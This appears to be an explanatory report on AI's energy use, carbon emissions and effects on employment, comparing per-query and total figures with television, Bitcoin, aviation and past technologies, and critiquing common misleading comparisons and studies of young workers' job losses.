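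The ten-second version counts the television viewer's screen but not the chatbot user's. If the user spends a minute reading the answer on a laptop that draws 30 watts, the laptop uses 0.5 watt-hours, twice as much as the prompt. Including the laptop's energy makes the prompt equal to about 28 seconds of television. Google made the same point about search in 2009, when it said that a user's own computer would use more energy during a search than Google did.

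The nine-hour version treats both sides alike but leaves out home routers and the rest of the internet, which probably matter more for video than for a few lines of text.

Someone deciding how to spend her evening should count the electricity her screens use, because she can turn the television off, but a company estimating how many data centres it will need should leave screens out. Even when screens are excluded, some services use more electricity than chatbots. TechRadar calculates that one prompt uses as much data-centre electricity as 3.3 seconds of cloud gaming, in which the data centre runs the game and streams the video to the player.

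### From one query to a day

Ordinary chatbot queries use little energy even in total, though critics of per-query figures usually object that small numbers add up. Ostrovsky calculates that an average American household would have to send over 400 messages a day to raise its energy use by 1 percent. TechRadar reports that OpenAI handles over 2.5 billion prompts a day. At 0.34 watt-hours each, those would need a steady supply of about 35 megawatts, while Ostrovsky puts the first phase of one planned Meta data centre at 1,700 megawatts.

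The comparison changes when people use agents, which take far more electricity than short answers. In Bahi's example, a day with twenty short answers, three reasoning answers, one long document, two images and one agent task uses 176 watt-hours, and the agent task accounts for 85 percent of that. The total is still only 0.6 percent of the household's daily 29,000 watt-hours. But a person who asks twenty short questions and gives agents ten tasks uses 1,510 watt-hours, or about 5 percent of the household's total.

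Bahi also calculates that a billion people each using 24 watt-hours a day would draw a steady gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Twenty short answers per person per day would take 0.3 gigawatts. Adding ten agent tasks each would raise that to 63 gigawatts, close to the average power that forecasters expect all the world's data centres to use in 2026. Bahi presents this as an illustration, not a forecast, and it relies on the shaky agent figures. Even so, people who think their AI use takes as much energy as a few seconds of television may be underestimating it by a factor of hundreds if they have started to use agents.

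### What users believe and how they respond

Patkar, Rani and colleagues (2026), in *From Perception to Action*, report that 88.3 percent of the 77 people they surveyed misestimated how much energy chatbots use. Most of the respondents worked in research or software, or were students. One question asked how a ChatGPT query compares with a Google search:

| Answer | People |
|---|---|
| Less energy | 2 |
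| The same | 2 |
| Twice as much | 6 |
| Five times as much | 37 |
| Ten times as much | 25 |
| Don't know | 5 |

Patkar and colleagues give the correct figures as 0.3 to 0.4 watt-hours for a query and about 0.04 for a search, a ratio of 7.5 to 10, so the 25 people who said "ten times" gave the best answer available. Yet 88.3 percent of 77 is 68 people, exactly the number who said two, five or ten times. Patkar and colleagues therefore seem to have marked the best answer as wrong, though they don't explain how they counted.

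The right answer also depends on how much energy a search uses. If a chatbot query uses 0.34 watt-hours, the two people who said "the same" were right by Google's figure of 0.3 watt-hours per search, while the 37 who said "five times" were right if a search uses 0.07. Google has not updated its figure since 2009, so there is no good way to choose between the two.

The timing was also unfair to respondents, who answered in March and April 2025, before OpenAI or Google had published a figure for a query and when most articles on the subject were repeating the ten-times claim. Another question asked how many prompts use as much energy as one full charge of an iPhone 14. Patkar and colleagues say the answer is 30 to 40, but the choices were 20, 50, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, so nobody could get it right. The survey shows that people's guesses varied widely, but it can't show that nearly nine in ten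 were wrong.

An outdated figure can also affect how people feel. Graves, Larrieu and colleagues (2025), in *GPTFOOTPRINT*, tested a browser extension that showed nine students how long the energy from their ChatGPT queries would power a light bulb. The calculation used 2.9 watt-hours per query, over eight times OpenAI's later figure. Several students said the extension made them feel guilty. The group's total queries still rose by 19 percent during the week, although with nine people that could easily be chance.

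Labels that compare one AI model with another seem to have a stronger effect. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) asked 365 people in the UK to choose between two fictional models, one with five stars for performance and one with three. When people saw only the stars, 4.7 percent chose the three-star model. When they also saw an energy label, which gave the five-star model an F and the three-star model a B, 39.3 percent chose the three-star model.

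Both models were secretly the same. Among people who saw the label, those who picked the "efficient" model were still less satisfied with it and rated its quality lower. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, but participants chose their own model, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The label worked even though it didn't show how much energy was at stake. A scale from A to G makes the better model easy to identify, but the gap between B and F could be 0.1 watt-hours or 100. A small trial gives some idea of the amounts. Patkar and colleagues gave 11 people a chatbot with an energy-saving mode for five days, and estimated that the group used 145 watt-hours less than if everyone had always chosen the most powerful mode. That saving is slightly less than the energy Bahi estimated for one agent task.

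### A page written by a person

Some defenders of AI compare it with the people who would otherwise do the work. In *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI than for humans* (2024), Tomlinson and colleagues estimated that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less carbon dioxide per page of text than a human writer. They assumed a person writes about 300 words an hour, so a 250-word page takes 50 minutes. An American's footprint is about 15 tonnes a year, or 1.7 kilograms an hour, so they attributed about 1.4 kilograms to the page.

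This is attributional accounting. Tomlinson and colleagues divided up the writer's annual emissions, so the page's share includes some of her heating, food and driving. The figure is a reasonable description of how carbon-intensive an American's time is, but it doesn't mean that the world emits 1.4 kilograms less when a chatbot writes the page.

Consequential accounting counts only the emissions that change when the writer hands the page to a chatbot. She doesn't stop eating or turn off her heating for those 50 minutes, so almost all of her 1.4 kilograms of emissions continue, and the chatbot's are added to them. She can save only some of her laptop's electricity. At 30 watts, 50 minutes of typing uses 25 watt-hours. If she spends ten minutes prompting and editing instead, the laptop uses 5 watt-hours and the chatbot adds 0.34. That saves about 20 watt-hours, but it cuts her electricity use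 by a factor of about five, not hundreds. If she gives the job to an agent that uses 150 watt-hours, it takes six times as much electricity as typing the page herself.

The savings could be larger if AI replaced a whole job, because the employer might close an office or the worker might stop commuting. But the worker will probably find another job and commute to it, and her household's emissions will continue either way.

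In February 2026, Altman defended AI's use of resources by saying that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human". He mentioned twenty years of life and all the food a person eats in that time. ISACA, an association for IT professionals, called this a false equivalence because people are valuable for more than their intelligence.

The arithmetic doesn't clearly favour AI either. Twenty years of food contains about 16 megawatt-hours of energy at 8,000 kilojoules a day, the figure Google gave for an adult. Epoch AI estimates that training a model like GPT-4o, which ran ChatGPT in early 2025, took 20 to 25 megawatts for about three months, or roughly 49,000 megawatt-hours. That equals the energy in the food of about 3,000 people up to the age of twenty. Altman could reply that this was only about 160 watt-hours for each of ChatGPT's 300 million users, and that growing and cooking food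 takes far more energy than the food contains. A critic could answer that AI companies use many times as much computing on experiments as on the final training run.

The energy used to raise people doesn't matter for a decision about whether to build or use a model, because it is the same either way. Parents don't raise children to supply the world with text, and those children will need food whether or not anyone trains another chatbot.

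### When cheap output means more output

Even if the estimated saving per page is correct, people can cancel it out by producing more pages. Economists call this a rebound effect. Greater efficiency makes something cheaper, so people use more of it. Klesel and Messer give the example of a driver who buys a more efficient car and then drives further. If the extra use outweighs the saving, the effect is called Jevons' paradox, which de Vries dates to 1865.

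The writer in the example used 25 watt-hours to type one page herself. With the chatbot and ten minutes of editing, each page takes a little over 5 watt-hours, so she no longer saves electricity if she produces five pages for every one she used to write. If nobody reads or edits the pages, she can generate about 70 with the same 25 watt-hours. A company that sends automatic reports to every customer could generate more than that in seconds.

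Joshi argues that much of AI's output is extra in this sense, because companies add chatbots to products without users asking for them. He adds that when AI does replace something, it often replaces a more efficient tool, such as a calculator. A human writer is the wrong baseline in those cases, since no one would have hired a person to do the sum.

Nobody seems to have measured how large the rebound is for AI writing. Klesel and Messer checked whether people who chose the "efficient" model then sent more or longer prompts, and found no difference, but their experiment was too small to detect a modest one. For AI as a whole, Ostrovsky says that larger models and growing demand have outweighed efficiency gains. Luccioni and colleagues note that standards for calculating avoided emissions already require analysts to define what would have happened otherwise and to account for rebound. Tomlinson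 and colleagues acknowledge leaving out rebound, so their ratio can't show whether AI writing raises or lowers total emissions.

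## AI's total electricity and emissions compared with countries, Bitcoin and aviation

Americans worry more about AI's effect on the environment than about the effect of meat or flying. In September 2025, the polling centre AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's energy institute, EPIC, asked 3,154 adults about the environmental impact of four industries. Forty-one percent were very or extremely concerned about AI, compared with 29 percent for cryptocurrency, 29 percent for meat production and 23 percent for air travel (AP-NORC, 2025). In EPIC's *Public Opinion on Energy & Climate* (2026), the figure for AI was 53 percent. AI was the only one of the four industries for which concern rose significantly, and among young Americans concern about AI rose from 38 to 60 percent.

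The order of their emissions is very different:

| Industry | Very or extremely concerned, 2025 | Rough yearly emissions (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 41% | 33–80 |
| Cryptocurrency | 29% | 67–89 |
| Meat | 29% | 6,200 |
| Air travel | 23% | 950 |

The AI range comes from de Vries-Gao's *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (2025). The cryptocurrency range assumes that mining's electricity is as carbon-intensive as the world average and that mining uses 150 to 200 terawatt-hours a year, the estimate in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). The meat figure is the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's 2023 estimate for all livestock, so it includes milk and eggs. It also converts methane into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. eWeek's *AI Surge in 2025 Generated As Much CO2 As NYC* (2025) puts AI's upper figure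 at over 8 percent of aviation emissions, which is consistent with an aviation total of about 950 million tonnes.

All four numbers are rough, but the gaps are too wide for that to matter much. Even at the top of its range, AI emits about a twelfth as much as aviation and less than a seventieth as much as livestock.

### Whether the order of concern is a mistake

The poll's order would be badly wrong as a ranking of today's emissions. But the pollsters asked how concerned people were, not how much they thought each industry emitted, so the poll doesn't show how many respondents believe AI emits more than flying. "Environmental impact" also covers water, land and local air pollution.

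People may reasonably worry about where AI is heading. According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50 percent in 2025. In *The AI Climate Hoax*, Joshi (2026) makes growth central to his case against the industry and notes that US utilities now cite data centres as a reason for keeping coal plants open.

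How far AI's growth justifies worrying about it before larger emitters depends on how long that growth lasts. Suppose AI emitted 60 million tonnes in 2025, its electricity gets no cleaner, and emissions from aviation and livestock stay level. If AI's emissions grow by 50 percent a year, they will match aviation's in about seven years and livestock's in about eleven. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use by 2030, and at that slower rate catching up would take about 13 and 21 years. Someone who expects the faster rate has a decent argument for worrying about AI before aviation. Early attention is also useful because it is easier to change plans for a data centre than to replace a finished one.

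A carbon total leaves out much of what worries people about data centres. In the 2026 poll, 63 percent were very concerned about their effect on electricity prices, 57 percent about water supplies and 53 percent about power cuts. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* reports similar results from a Quinnipiac University poll, in which 65 percent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, most often because of electricity costs.

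The evidence on electricity prices is mixed. Ostrovsky cites a Berkeley laboratory study in which states whose electricity use grew tended to have lower average prices, because utilities could spread the cost of the grid over more sales. But in early 2026 wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76 percent higher than a year before, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Other observers blame poor forecasts by the grid operator. Eating steak or flying on holiday doesn't raise other people's electricity bills, so comparing AI with these activities leaves out this possible harm.

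Novelty and perceived benefit probably matter too, as they seem to with other risks. Meat-eaters and airline passengers know what they get in return for the emissions, while about two in five Americans told EPIC that AI would do more to hurt society than help it. Using AI doesn't seem to be enough to make people favour it. In Verasight's *Most Americans use AI, but oppose building more data centers* (2026), 73 percent of respondents used AI at least once a month and 62 percent opposed building more data centres.

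Ignorance alone is a poor explanation, because college graduates were more concerned about AI in 2025 than people who hadn't finished high school (45 percent compared with 25 percent). But graduates may have read more news about AI's energy use, much of which repeated bad numbers. The most likely explanation is that many people overestimate AI's present emissions, and many also have worries that a correct figure wouldn't settle. People may also worry too little about meat.

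### Countries

Most comparisons between AI and whole countries go back to Alex de Vries, whose 2023 article also supplied the figures for the experiment on AI's electricity use described earlier. His first scenario, which matches Ireland's 29.2 terawatt-hours, assumes that Google would need 512,821 servers to add a chatbot to every search, and that each server would draw 6.5 kilowatts continuously.

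De Vries called this a worst case and thought it unlikely to happen quickly, partly because the chipmaker Nvidia couldn't build the servers fast enough. In an interview for Scientific American's *The AI Boom Could Use a Shocking Amount of Electricity*, he again made the estimate conditional on Google converting every search. Some headlines omitted that condition, such as The Next Web's *Google's AI could soon consume as much electricity as Ireland, study finds* (2023).

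De Vries's second scenario estimated worldwide use from a forecast that Nvidia would ship 1.5 million AI servers in 2027. He assumed that each server would run at its full power of 6.5 to 10.2 kilowatts all year, which gives a total of 85 to 134 terawatt-hours. Assuming constant full power makes the estimate higher, while leaving out cooling and servers shipped in earlier years makes it lower. The only country his article mentions is Ireland. News coverage added comparisons with the Netherlands, Argentina and Sweden, and EM360Tech mistakenly attributed the worldwide total to Google alone.

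Newer figures show that one scenario was too high and the other too low. The IEA estimates that answering all the world's conventional internet searches with simple AI queries would take less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under a seventh of the Ireland figure. But AI-focused data centres used about 155 terawatt-hours in 2025, more than the top of de Vries's range for 2027. Each simple query takes much less energy than he assumed, but companies have installed far more servers and use them for more demanding tasks.

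Companies don't publish how much electricity their AI uses, so de Vries, who now writes as de Vries-Gao, has tried to work it out from the supply of chips. De Vries-Gao (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, starts with a packaging step that nearly all advanced AI chips go through at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Analysts' estimates of TSMC's packaging capacity show roughly how many chips Nvidia and its rival AMD could have made in 2023 and 2024. The calculation then goes as follows:

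- Those chips have a combined power rating of 3.8 gigawatts.
- If TSMC's other customers made chips in proportion to their share of the capacity, the total rises to 6.7 gigawatts.
- The rest of each computer brings it to 12 gigawatts.
- The machines run at about 65 percent of full power and need another 20 percent for cooling and other overheads, so they draw 9.4 gigawatts on average, or 82 terawatt-hours a year.

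The estimate is 46 terawatt-hours if TSMC's other customers are left out. De Vries-Gao compared the range with the electricity use of Switzerland, Austria and Finland. TSMC planned to double its capacity again in 2025, which could have brought AI's demand to 23 gigawatts by the end of that year.

The emissions range in the first table comes from the same calculation. Its lower end, 32.6 million tonnes, assumes that AI drew 9.4 gigawatts throughout 2025. Its upper end, 79.7 million, assumes 23 gigawatts all year, a level AI could have reached only in December. The midpoint is about 56 million tonnes. The IEA's 155 terawatt-hours would produce about 61 million at the same carbon intensity, so two quite different methods give nearly the same answer. New York City emitted 52.2 million tonnes in 2023, so eWeek's headline comparison is roughly right.

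A writer can make the 155 terawatt-hours look large or small by choosing the baseline:

| Baseline | AI's electricity use in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Ireland's electricity | 5.3 times as much |
| The United Kingdom's electricity | 58% |
| The world's electricity | 0.5% |
| The world's primary energy, including fuel for cars, heating and industry | 0.1–0.2% |

Even a small country sounds enormous because people picture all its homes, trains and factories. Ireland, for example, has only about five million people and uses less than a thousandth of the world's electricity. Few readers know how much electricity any country uses, so they can't easily spot a bad comparison. Van de Graaf (2025), in *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race*, writes that data centres use about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, "roughly the same as the United Kingdom". But by de Vries-Gao's figures, data centres use at least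 one and a half times as much as Britain, which uses about 269 terawatt-hours a year. Our World in Data used Germany for its comparison, which is a much closer match.

Comparing data centres' electricity use with a country's is more useful when the data centres are in that country. Data centres use more than 20 percent of Ireland's electricity and over a quarter of Virginia's. In the United States as a whole they use 5 percent, of which AI-focused data centres account for about 2 percentage points. By comparison, air conditioning uses 12 percent of American electricity and lighting 8 percent. Irish grid planners need to know the share for Ireland, and it would not help them to learn that AI worldwide uses five times as much electricity as their country.

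Projections can also be compared with different baselines. The IEA expects the world's data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, which it describes both as slightly more than Japan uses today and as about 3 percent of the world's electricity. AI-focused centres would account for 465 terawatt-hours of that. Their use would have to grow by an average of 62 terawatt-hours a year, about twice Ireland's annual electricity use. This increase looks smaller beside the growth in global demand. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reports that demand rose by 3 percent in 2025, mainly because of industry, household appliances and commercial buildings. Data centres of all kinds contributed about 70 terawatt-hours to that rise, which totalled over 900.

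The IEA's forecast may be too low. Ostrovsky calculates that if current trends continue, AI data centres in the United States alone could draw 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade, close to the 120 gigawatts that all of American industry averaged in 2025. If they drew that much all year, they would use 876 terawatt-hours, nearly twice what the IEA expects from AI-focused data centres worldwide.

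### Bitcoin

AI-focused data centres used about 155 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, similar to the 150 to 200 used by cryptocurrency mining. If AI's electricity use grows by another 50 percent in 2026, it will reach about 230 terawatt-hours and clearly overtake mining's.

Comparing AI's electricity use with Bitcoin mining's requires separating AI from other computing. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, but two-thirds of that went to facilities that mainly handle services such as email, video streaming and online banking. Treating the whole amount as AI's would suggest that AI uses about three times as much electricity as mining. S&P Global's 2025 figure for data centres is higher, at 788 terawatt-hours, partly because it includes mining, so comparing it with Bitcoin's figure counts Bitcoin on both sides.

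Even "AI-focused" is a loose category. The IEA earlier estimated that AI accounted for 15 percent of data centres' electricity in 2024, or about 62 terawatt-hours. Its newer figures imply that AI-focused data centres used about 103 terawatt-hours that year. The earlier estimate covers AI computing, while the newer figure covers entire data centres, where some of the computing may not be AI.

Opinions about usefulness also affect how people read the comparison. Someone who thinks Bitcoin is worthless will take "AI uses as much electricity as Bitcoin" as an accusation, while a Bitcoin investor might take it as a sign that neither uses too much. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson et al., 2021) addressed usefulness explicitly, stating that about 70 million people had Bitcoin wallets, while Google served billions of people with a tenth of Bitcoin's energy. Most of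 the team worked at Google, but energy per person served is a reasonable comparison if the services are worth about the same to each person.

They also calculated that each Bitcoin purchase took about 700 kilowatt-hours on average and produced as much carbon dioxide as 750,000 credit card swipes. But miners decide how many machines to run based mainly on how much they can earn, so making or giving up a single purchase changes their electricity use by almost nothing.

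When judging usefulness, it is better to ask whether the same service could run on less electricity. Some cryptocurrency could. Ethereum, the second-largest, replaced mining with another method in September 2022 and may have cut its electricity use by as much as 80.7 terawatt-hours a year, more than Switzerland uses. AI companies have no comparable single change to make. The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but total use has kept rising. Some of the chips that Ethereum's miners no longer needed have been used for AI.

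### Aviation

Aviation produces about 2.5 percent of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, and AI about 0.2 percent. Aviation also warms the climate in a way that data centres do not, because aircraft leave contrails, trails of ice crystals that can spread into thin clouds and trap heat. David Lee and colleagues estimated in 2021 that aviation was warming the climate about three times as fast as its carbon dioxide alone would, mostly because of contrails. This multiplier is uncertain, and it depends on the period considered because contrails last for hours and carbon dioxide for centuries.

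The table compares AI with aviation today and in the IEA's projection for 2030. It assumes that AI's electricity stays as carbon-intensive as data centres' electricity was in 2024, and that aviation's emissions grow by 2 percent a year, roughly their long-run rate.

| | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by AI-focused data centres (terawatt-hours) | 155 | 465 |
| AI's carbon dioxide (million tonnes) | 61 | 184 |
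| As a share of aviation's carbon dioxide | 6% | 18% |
| As a share of aviation's warming, with contrails | 2% | 6% |

The 2030 figures for AI probably slightly overstate the emissions from that amount of electricity, because the IEA expects power to become cleaner. It projects that all data centres together will cause about 350 million tonnes of emissions in 2035, or 2 percent of the electricity sector's total.

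Comparing energy instead of emissions gives a different ratio. The jet fuel that produces 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide contains about 3,600 terawatt-hours of energy, so AI uses about 4 percent as much energy as aviation. But a power station that burns coal or gas loses much of the fuel's energy as heat, so a terawatt-hour of electricity can cause more emissions than a terawatt-hour of jet fuel. Emissions are therefore the better measure for comparing effects on the climate.

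Electricity is also much easier to decarbonise than aviation. A data centre can run the same computers on wind, solar or nuclear power, while long-haul aircraft still depend on liquid fuel. AI's emissions could therefore fall even as its electricity use rises. So far, however, according to Ostrovsky, the non-renewable share of data centres' energy has risen from about 60 percent in 2020 to 65 percent in 2026, against 57 percent for the US grid. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) pointed out in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* that even renewable energy is limited, and that the energy for training a model might be better used to heat a family's home.

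Comparisons with flights can confuse one passenger's share of the emissions with those of the whole aircraft. Crimmins (2025), in *ChatGPT produces the same amount of CO2 emissions as 260 flights*, reports a web-hosting company's estimate that ChatGPT emitted 260,930 kilograms of carbon dioxide a month, equal to 260 flights from New York to London. That is about one tonne per flight, which is one passenger's share. Patterson and colleagues give 180 tonnes for a whole jet's round trip between San Francisco and New York, so ChatGPT's monthly emissions equalled about one and a half of those trips. Divided among the 164 million monthly users Crimmins mentions, the emissions came to 1.6 grams each.

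### Five cars

Another well-known claim is that training an AI model emits as much carbon dioxide as five cars over their lifetimes. It comes from a table that Strubell and colleagues published in 2019:

| Activity | Carbon dioxide equivalent (pounds) |
|---|---|
| One passenger's flight between New York and San Francisco | 1,984 |
| An average car over its lifetime, including fuel | 126,000 |
| Training one language model, the "big" Transformer | 192 |
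| The same model with "neural architecture search" | 626,155 |

Only the last row, which covers neural architecture search, matches the emissions of five cars. This automated procedure tries out many model designs to find a better one. Researchers don't repeat it each time they train a model, because they can reuse the design it finds. Training the model once produced about a tenth of the emissions of one passenger's flight.

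The estimate for the search was also far too high. Google's researchers had run the search on a small version of the task to save time and money, but Strubell and colleagues assumed that they had used the full-sized one. Patterson and colleagues, who included one of the search's original researchers, concluded that the energy estimate was 18.7 times too high for an average organisation. For Google, which had efficient chips and data centres, the emissions estimate was 88 times too high. The search emitted 3.2 tonnes, about 6 percent of a car's lifetime total. Google had the measurements, though it also had an interest in a low number. Patterson and colleagues acknowledged that outsiders could easily have missed the shortcut.

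They also argued that the search saved more emissions than it produced. Google later used the design from the search to train a chatbot called Meena, which cut emissions by 48.5 tonnes compared with using the older design, about 15 times what the search had emitted.

According to Luccioni and colleagues, who include Strubell, the claim spread after one of the 2019 paper's authors posted the table on Twitter and news outlets including *MIT Technology Review* and *Forbes* reported it. Readers took the search to be typical of AI training. In 2025, Luccioni and colleagues checked 100 articles on ChatGPT's energy use and found that nine still repeated the claim.

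Researchers have repeated it too. *Evidence-based clinical engineering*, a 2023 paper, applies the figure to "a small NLP model", meaning a language model, and equates it to 125 return flights from New York to Beijing. Each flight again counts only one passenger's share of the emissions, a little over two tonnes. *Why transparency matters for sustainable data centers and carbon-neutral artificial intelligence (AI)*, from October 2025, says that training a model with 213 million parameters emits as much as five cars. That model is the Transformer in the table, and training it emitted 192 pounds.

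Forecasts from Google's side have been no more accurate. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), again co-written by Patterson, reported that better models, chips and data centres could cut the emissions from training a model of the same quality 65-fold in two years. But companies used much of that efficiency to train bigger models, and "five cars" is now too low a figure for the largest ones. Training GPT-3, from 2020, emitted about 552 tonnes, as much as ten cars. Google reports about 1,248 tonnes for its Gemma family, or 22 cars, and Meta reports 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family, or about 200 cars.

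## Job losses compared with past technologies and less exposed workers

Analysts can estimate AI's emissions from chips and power stations, but nobody keeps a record of the jobs lost to AI. Employers rarely announce when they decide not to hire someone. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a study by the French Treasury (DG Trésor), concludes that researchers can't yet determine AI's total effect on jobs. It adds that companies sometimes blame AI for layoffs they are making for other reasons.

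The meaning of "AI is costing jobs" depends on what researchers compare employment with. It can mean that employment is lower than it was last year, lower than among similar workers whom AI affects less, lower than it was after earlier technologies arrived, or lower than it would be without AI.

Suppose a region had 200 young workers in 2022. Half had exposed jobs, such as bookkeeping, in which AI can do many of the tasks. The other half had less exposed jobs, such as plumbing. By 2026, the first group had shrunk from 100 to 89, and the second had grown from 100 to 110.

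| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Exposed workers now and last year (91) | 2% fewer |
| Exposed workers now and in 2022 (100) | 11% fewer |
| Exposed workers (89) and their peers (110) | 19% fewer |
| All young workers now (199) and in 2022 (200) | 0.5% fewer |

The 19 percent gap includes both the 11 jobs that disappeared and the 10 jobs that the exposed group would have added if it had grown as fast as its peers. It is therefore larger than the share of jobs that disappeared, though the two are easy to confuse.

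None of the four rows shows what would have happened without AI. If the exposed group would also have grown to 110, AI reduced its employment by 21 jobs. But suppose AI led six young people to become plumbers instead of bookkeepers. Without AI there would have been 95 exposed workers and 104 others, so AI reduced exposed employment by about 6 percent and left total employment unchanged. The comparison with peers counts those six people twice, because they are missing from the exposed group and included in the other.

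### The Stanford payroll study

The invented figures are close to real ones. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three. In July 2025 the shortfall was 15 percent.

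The same records show much milder results with other baselines. Employment of all 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 1.9 percent. Among workers of all ages, employment rose by about 4 percent in the most exposed group of occupations, compared with 6 percent in the whole sample. Older workers in exposed jobs showed no gap like the one for young workers.

Few of the young people lost a job, either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms were hiring fewer of them, while the rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell at least as much as in other jobs. A graduate who can't find a first job may be worse off because of AI, but layoff counts won't include her.

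Comparing young workers in more exposed occupations with those in less exposed ones removes the effect of anything that hits both groups equally, such as a weak economy, but not of anything that hits exposed occupations harder for reasons unrelated to AI. Economists at Google blamed the job losses on interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared.

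Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by comparing the most exposed group of occupations with the least exposed, while holding other characteristics of the occupations constant:

| What they held constant | Gap for 22- to 25-year-olds (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Availability of remote work | −15 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 |
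| All three | −8 |

Interest rates made no difference here, but the measure of sensitivity to rates uses pre-2020 data and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected offices. In February, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reported that once the researchers accounted for each firm's overall hiring, the decline became notable only in 2024. That timing fits AI better than interest rates, since few employers could have reorganised around ChatGPT within weeks of its launch. But the August summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, reports that estimates adjusted for firms' hiring have become more sensitive to the researchers' choices.

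Education is the more serious problem. Holding it constant halves the gap, and the −8 in the last row could be due to chance. If something else has gone wrong for graduates, such as worse schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is the better estimate of AI's effect. But AI may be best at the knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates removes part of that effect. The records don't show which explanation is right, so the most defensible answer is a range, from about 8 or 9 points to 18.

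Another objection is that the comparison starts from a peak. Technology companies hired heavily after the pandemic and then stopped, which would make any later year look bad beside 2022. But leaving out computer occupations barely changed the result, and leaving out technology firms reduced it only slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also followed a smaller set of firms back to 2018. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, returned to its old level by November 2022, and then fell about 17 points further. A comparison starting in mid-2020 would therefore show a fall of about 30 points. November 2022 looks like a fair starting point, but the 13-point swing before ChatGPT existed shows that employment in these occupations can diverge substantially without it.

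Firms that use ADP may also be unusual. In a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was only 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024 and could have been zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP records over about the same period. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ mainly on education, health and public administration. The evidence that AI has cut young people's employment is therefore stronger for finance or software than for the whole economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and don't claim that AI caused them.

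### Other workers, firms and countries

Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler think that many studies have mistaken the effect of remote work for the effect of AI. Many of the jobs AI can help with can also be done from home, and managers may be reluctant to train beginners they rarely meet. According to HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*, they examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in four English-speaking countries. Once they separated the two influences, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI largely disappeared. Brynjolfsson's Stanford team tried to reproduce this with ADP payroll records and still found an effect of AI. The disagreement probably comes from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles instead of payrolls.

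Apparent harm to a group of workers can disappear when they are compared with different peers. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who have no degree. In the summer of 2026, recent graduates' unemployment didn't rise significantly relative to either group, even when Fairlie and Wu included people who said they wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed.

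That result and the Stanford one can both be true. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café lowers employment in programming without raising the unemployment rate. The US Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) suggests that this happens. New graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 percent lower, partly because they moved into sectors that pay less. A politician who asks only whether graduates have jobs will miss the lower earnings and the move to other sectors.

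In October 2026, France's central bank, the Banque de France, published work by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues in *Generative AI* showing a similar pattern in France. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in the occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the tasks. Contract terminations have fallen too. Total employment at firms that use AI intensively doesn't differ significantly from that at other firms.

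The last finding is reassuring about firms that use AI but less so about jobs in general. If a firm uses AI to win customers from a rival, it may keep all its staff while the rival lays people off, and comparing the two will make AI look good for employment. If both firms instead benefit from a growing market, the comparison will show no effect even though there is a positive one.

The choice of comparison group matters even more in Canada. In November 2026 Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame for a decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' report on the study. Anyone who looked only at exposed jobs might have blamed AI for the fall there. Mehdi and Frenette's earlier study, *Canadian employment trends in the era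 of generative artificial intelligence*, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of exposure. The Bank of Canada's *Les premiers signes d'un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l'IA* also reports little sign of a large effect, but it notes hints that some people find it harder to get work in the most exposed occupations.

Together, these studies indicate that a large loss of jobs across the economy is unlikely to have happened so far. Young people are fairly likely to be finding it harder to enter some exposed occupations, but it is uncertain how much of this is due to AI.

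### Computers and the internet

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, uses past technologies as its baseline. Its researchers compare how quickly the share of workers in each occupation has changed since ChatGPT's launch with how quickly it changed over similar periods after computers and the internet arrived.

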